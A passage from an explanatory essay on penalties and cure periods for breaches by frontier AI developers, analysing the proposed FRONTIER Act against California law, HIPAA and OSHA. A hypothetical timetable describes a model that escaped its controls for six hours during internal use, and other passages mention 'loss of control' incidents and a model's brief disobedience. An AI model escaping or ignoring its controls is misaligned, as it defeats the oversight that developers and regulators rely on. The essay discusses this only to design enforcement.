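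The chance of detection determines how much an unpenalized first breach is worth. In the earlier example, such a breach was worth $50 million on average, but if the regulator always noticed within a week, it would be worth less than $400,000.

When the answers conflict, a breach that is unlikely to be detected should usually get no cure period, because allowing one would reward developers for hiding it. The enforcer can still order the developer to correct the breach at once, and the developer also owes the penalty.

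| Breach | Can the harm be undone? | Does it grow? | Is the duty clear? | Is a first breach likely to be found? | Cure period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing publication | Mostly | Slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few weeks |
| Late incident report | Often not | Yes | The deadline is, the definition less so | No | No |
| False safety statement | Partly | Yes, as more people rely on it | Usually | No | Only for honest mistakes |
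| Stolen model weights | No | Yes | Depends on the security promise | Sometimes | Only for a flaw nobody has exploited |
| Dangerous internal deployment | Only before something goes wrong | Yes, possibly within hours | Depends on the framework | No | No, and an immediate order to stop |

Giving a developer two or three weeks to publish a missing framework would do the public little harm. A company that has just crossed a revenue threshold may not have realized that the law now applies to it. Each developer should get this extra time only once, or it could publish late every year. An inadequate framework is a harder case, because the developer may already have launched models under the framework's vague promises.

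A state can use an incident report to warn other developers about the same weakness. If the report arrives 40 days late, one of them may already have had the same accident. It is sometimes unclear whether an event counts as an incident, but a developer in doubt can file early and amend the report later, so it has little need for a cure period for late reports.

A developer can correct a false safety statement, but by then a customer may have bought the product or a regulator may have closed an inquiry. If the mistake was honest and the developer corrects it promptly after noticing it, a penalty achieves little. A deliberate lie, however, benefits the developer until someone exposes it. It is therefore sensible to use state of mind to decide who gets time to correct a false statement, as Colorado does.

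When model weights are stolen, the developer is the victim of the theft, and its breach is the failure to provide the security it promised. If nobody has used an unlocked server to get in, the developer can correct the breach in an hour by locking it. Once a thief has copied the weights, he can make more copies, and later compliance won't get them back. Two developers with the same flaw may therefore be treated differently because only one was unlucky. If a developer's logs are too poor to show whether anyone copied the weights, the law should assume that someone did. Otherwise, the developer would get a cure period because it kept poor logs.

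Dangerous internal deployment should not get a penalty-free cure period. Outsiders can't see it, so a developer could hide it and, if caught, escape any penalty by switching the model off, which can take only minutes.

### Health privacy: 30 days from when the company should have known

American health privacy law grades penalties by fault and also allows time for correction. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical information. Congress introduced the graded penalties in 2009. The amounts below come from the department's August 2024 inflation adjustment, and later adjustments change them only slightly.

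| State of mind | Penalty per violation if corrected within 30 days | Penalty per violation if not |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know and couldn't have known with reasonable diligence | None | $141 to $71,162 |
| Reasonable cause, without willful neglect | None | $1,424 to $71,162 |
| Willful neglect | $14,232 to $71,162 | $71,162 to $2,134,831 |

Willful neglect means consciously and intentionally failing to comply with a duty, or being recklessly indifferent to it. Correcting such a breach lowers the penalty but never removes it.

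The 30 days start when the organization knew of the violation or would have known with reasonable diligence. The department can allow more time. Suppose a hospital technician notices on 1 May that patient records are open to anyone on the internet, and the department hears about it in September. If the hospital closed the gap in May and had not willfully neglected its duties, it owes no penalty. If it waited for the department's letter and then closed the gap within a week, it acted months too late. A hospital gains nothing by waiting for notice, whereas a company might under the Texas law.

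This rule would work well for accidental breaches by AI developers. Deliberately skipping tests would count as willful neglect, so a developer that did it could never avoid a penalty by correcting the breach. But the penalties would have to be much larger. The maximum for identical violations in a calendar year is $2,134,831, less than half of the $5 million that the developer in the earlier example saved in a single quarter. Since 2019 the department has also chosen to apply lower annual limits to everything except uncorrected willful neglect.

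### Workplace safety: a date for correction and a daily charge for missing it

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety law. If an inspector finds a saw without a guard, OSHA can issue a citation that sets a deadline for correcting the problem. The employer can owe one penalty for the missing guard and another for each day past the deadline that the saw remains unguarded. In January 2025, OSHA set the maximum at $16,550 for the original violation, $16,550 for each day past the deadline, and $165,514 for a willful or repeated violation.

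An employer that leaves the saw unguarded for 10 days after the deadline could therefore owe $165,500 for the delay and $16,550 for the original violation. If it fits the guard on time, it avoids only the daily penalties. This law also has a mild fault requirement, because a violation doesn't count as "serious" if the employer didn't know of it and couldn't have known with reasonable diligence.

OSHA's main weakness as a model for AI is that when an employer contests a citation in good faith, the time for correction doesn't start until an independent review commission issues a final order. The hazard can remain in the meantime. Even when workers are in imminent danger, OSHA can't close the site itself and has to ask a federal court to do so. A dangerous internal deployment would need an order that takes effect before any challenge to it is heard.

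### What the FRONTIER bill would penalize

A bill in Congress, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), combines strict penalties, a knowledge requirement, time to respond and emergency orders. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

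The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as California. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Each group has more duties than the one below it.

Most of the penalties are strict. A developer that breaks one of the transparency and reporting rules owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The same clause covers large developers that fail to comply with their own published frameworks. The enforcer doesn't have to prove fault or warn the developer. A state attorney general must normally notify the federal government before suing, but doesn't have to notify the developer. Unlike California's penalties,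 these also apply to smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents.

Daily penalties make the bill much tougher than California's law. In the earlier example, the developer discovered an incident on 1 March and reported it on 25 April. The bill has the same 72-hour deadline as Illinois, so the report would be 52 days late and the maximum penalty would be $52 million instead of $1 million. For skipped tests, daily penalties over a 90-day quarter could reach $90 million, more than the $50 million needed for deterrence in the earlier example. A court could impose far less, though. It could also treat a skipped test as a single violation on the day of the launch, because the bill doesn't explain when a violation continues.

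The bill also counts more events as incidents, including any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer whose model briefly ignores an instruction may not know whether it must file a report within three days.

The bill's rule on false statements is weaker than California's. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in the transparency report it publishes with a new model. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith adds little, since a developer rarely acts in good faith when it makes a statement it knows is inaccurate. The developer would owe nothing for the employee's unchecked claim, as under New York's repealed version of the RAISE Act, while in California it could owe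 up to $1 million. The rule also doesn't cover press releases or claims on social media.

The bill omits the knowledge requirement from two other clauses on false statements. A large developer that gives false information when it registers owes $10,000 a day, and a very large developer owes up to $1 million for a material misrepresentation in its reply to an independent assessment.

By the four tests, the bill is harshest on breaches that could most safely be given a cure period. A large developer that publishes its framework a week late could owe $7 million, although anyone could have seen that the framework was missing and a letter would probably have been enough to get it published. The attorney general can still choose to send that letter.

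### Does a developer have to carry out its corrective plan?

Every very large developer must hire an independent verification organization, which the Commerce Department licenses. It assesses the developer's safety measures at least every six months, including those for internal use, and sends each report to the developer and the department at the same time. The bill then sets three deadlines:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the assessor a written description of what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
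2. Within another seven days, the assessor gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion.

The developer has 14 days to answer, but this is not a cure period, because answering on time doesn't cancel the penalty for any breach the assessor found. The bill penalizes a missing answer, a refusal to give the assessor access and a misleading summary. It contains no general duty to carry out the corrective actions a developer describes, so failing to carry them out is not alone grounds for a penalty.

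An attorney general would have to find another way to reach the broken plan:

- If the problem was already a breach of the developer's own framework, the strict penalty for that breach applies. The same is true if the developer wrote the corrective action into its framework and then didn't carry it out.
- If the developer included the plan in its summary to the department, the attorney general could call it a misrepresentation. But a promise about the future is normally a misrepresentation only if the developer never meant to keep it, so the case would require proof of intent after all.
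- The department can order another assessment to check whether the developer has acted. The developer must cooperate, but the assessment produces only another report.
- The department must write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action". That phrase may refer to the assessors rather than the developers, and the penalty clause doesn't mention breaches of the rules.

The bill's drafters expected some developers to ignore an assessor's advice. An assessor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, but it keeps the license if it recommended adequate measures and the developer failed to take them. The bill does not punish the developer in that situation.

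The penalty clause also seems to contain a mistake. It lists the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which places no duties on developers, but leaves out the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. A very large developer could therefore destroy those records without owing a penalty under that clause.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined changes that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These changes could close the gap, depending on their wording.

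### Notice and cure before an emergency order

The bill gives developers an actual chance to cure only when a model is dangerous enough to justify an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to cure and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act first, but must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterward.

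Curing the danger prevents the order but doesn't cancel penalties for earlier breaches, so the developer can't use the cure period to escape penalties for a first breach. A cure period still looks out of place here because the harm may be permanent and could grow by the hour, but the bill sets no minimum length, so the Secretary could allow just a few hours.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Courts can block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and a lawsuit against a final order doesn't automatically suspend it. The developer therefore has to stop while it contests the order, unlike an employer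 that contests an OSHA citation.

Violating an order carries a strict penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The federal attorney general therefore has to prove a state of mind only to convict someone of the crime.

### One breach on the bill's timetable

Suppose the bill is law, all its duties apply and a very large developer has promised in its framework to run a containment test before using any model internally:

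| Date | What happens | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer starts using a model internally without the test | $1 million, or $1 million a day if the violation continues |
| 10 March | An engineer reads logs showing that the model escaped its controls for six hours, so a report is due on 13 March | None yet |
| 20 March | The developer reports the incident | $7 million for seven days' delay |
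| 1 April | The assessor's report recommends isolating the model | None |
| 15 April | The developer replies that it will isolate the model by 31 May | None |
| 22 April | The assessor finds the plan adequate | None |
| 1 May | The developer sends its summary to the department | None |
| 31 May | The developer has not isolated the model | None for breaking the plan itself |
| 10 June | The assessor decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary | None |
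| 14 June | The Secretary gives notice and two days to cure | None |
| 17 June | The developer has done nothing, and the Secretary orders it to stop using the model immediately | None |
| 22 June | The developer shuts the model down | $50 million for five days' defiance |

The total depends mainly on how a court counts the missing test. If the court treats it as one violation, the developer could owe up to $58 million. If the court finds that the violation continued for the 108 days before the order, the maximum would be $165 million. Executives who deliberately kept the model running after 17 June could also go to prison.

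Between 31 May and 10 June, the developer had broken its promise to the assessor, and the government had no specific penalty for that. An attorney general could have sued over the missing containment test, but only because the developer had promised one. If the framework had not mentioned the test, the department would have had to wait until the danger became imminent before acting.

Under California's law, the developer could owe up to $1 million for the missing test. It would owe nothing for the late report unless the escape met the law's narrower definition of an incident. The law does not provide for emergency orders.

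### Objections to the bill

The most common complaint from people who want stronger rules is that the bill would override state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state might argue that duties it imposed before the bill passed aren't "new", but the summary would weaken that argument.

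Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year period came from a June draft. The July bill has no end date, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

The bill sets no separate date for overriding state laws, so it would presumably override them as soon as it became law. But developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For up to six months, a developer might not have to report a critical safety incident to anyone under state or federal law.

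States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection laws that don't single out AI developers. California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, because both of its claims rest on such laws.

Supporters answer that one national standard doesn't have to mean weak enforcement. Describing the June draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) argued that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government wouldn't be "a single point of failure". The bill is clearly stronger than the state laws on penalties but weaker on careless false statements, and states could no longer fill that gap with their own rules for frontier developers.

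Other critics, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), want more severe enforcement. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the higher penalties might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER bill explicitly covers internal use.

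People who find the bill too strong can point to its daily penalties for breaching unclear duties. Suppose a developer reasonably concludes that a model's brief disobedience wasn't a loss of control, and a court disagrees 200 days later. The maximum penalty would be $200 million, with no good-faith exception. A cure period limited to honest disputes about the definition of loss of control would answer this objection without helping developers that hide obvious incidents. Companies may also object that the government could shut down a valuable model for weeks before a court could examine the evidence.

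The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but the technology industry mainly argues for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this argument to the panel Keith covered, saying that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker here because the bill's duties apply only to companies that train frontier models, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies that spend billions.

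Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override only the weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. That is difficult to decide for California's law, which has lower penalties than the bill but also punishes careless false statements. California's law might not survive if a court compared the two laws as a whole, but its rule on false statements could survive if the court compared them clause by clause.

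Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and that she may go ahead without him. The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The current bill expires with this Congress in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, could still veto it, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
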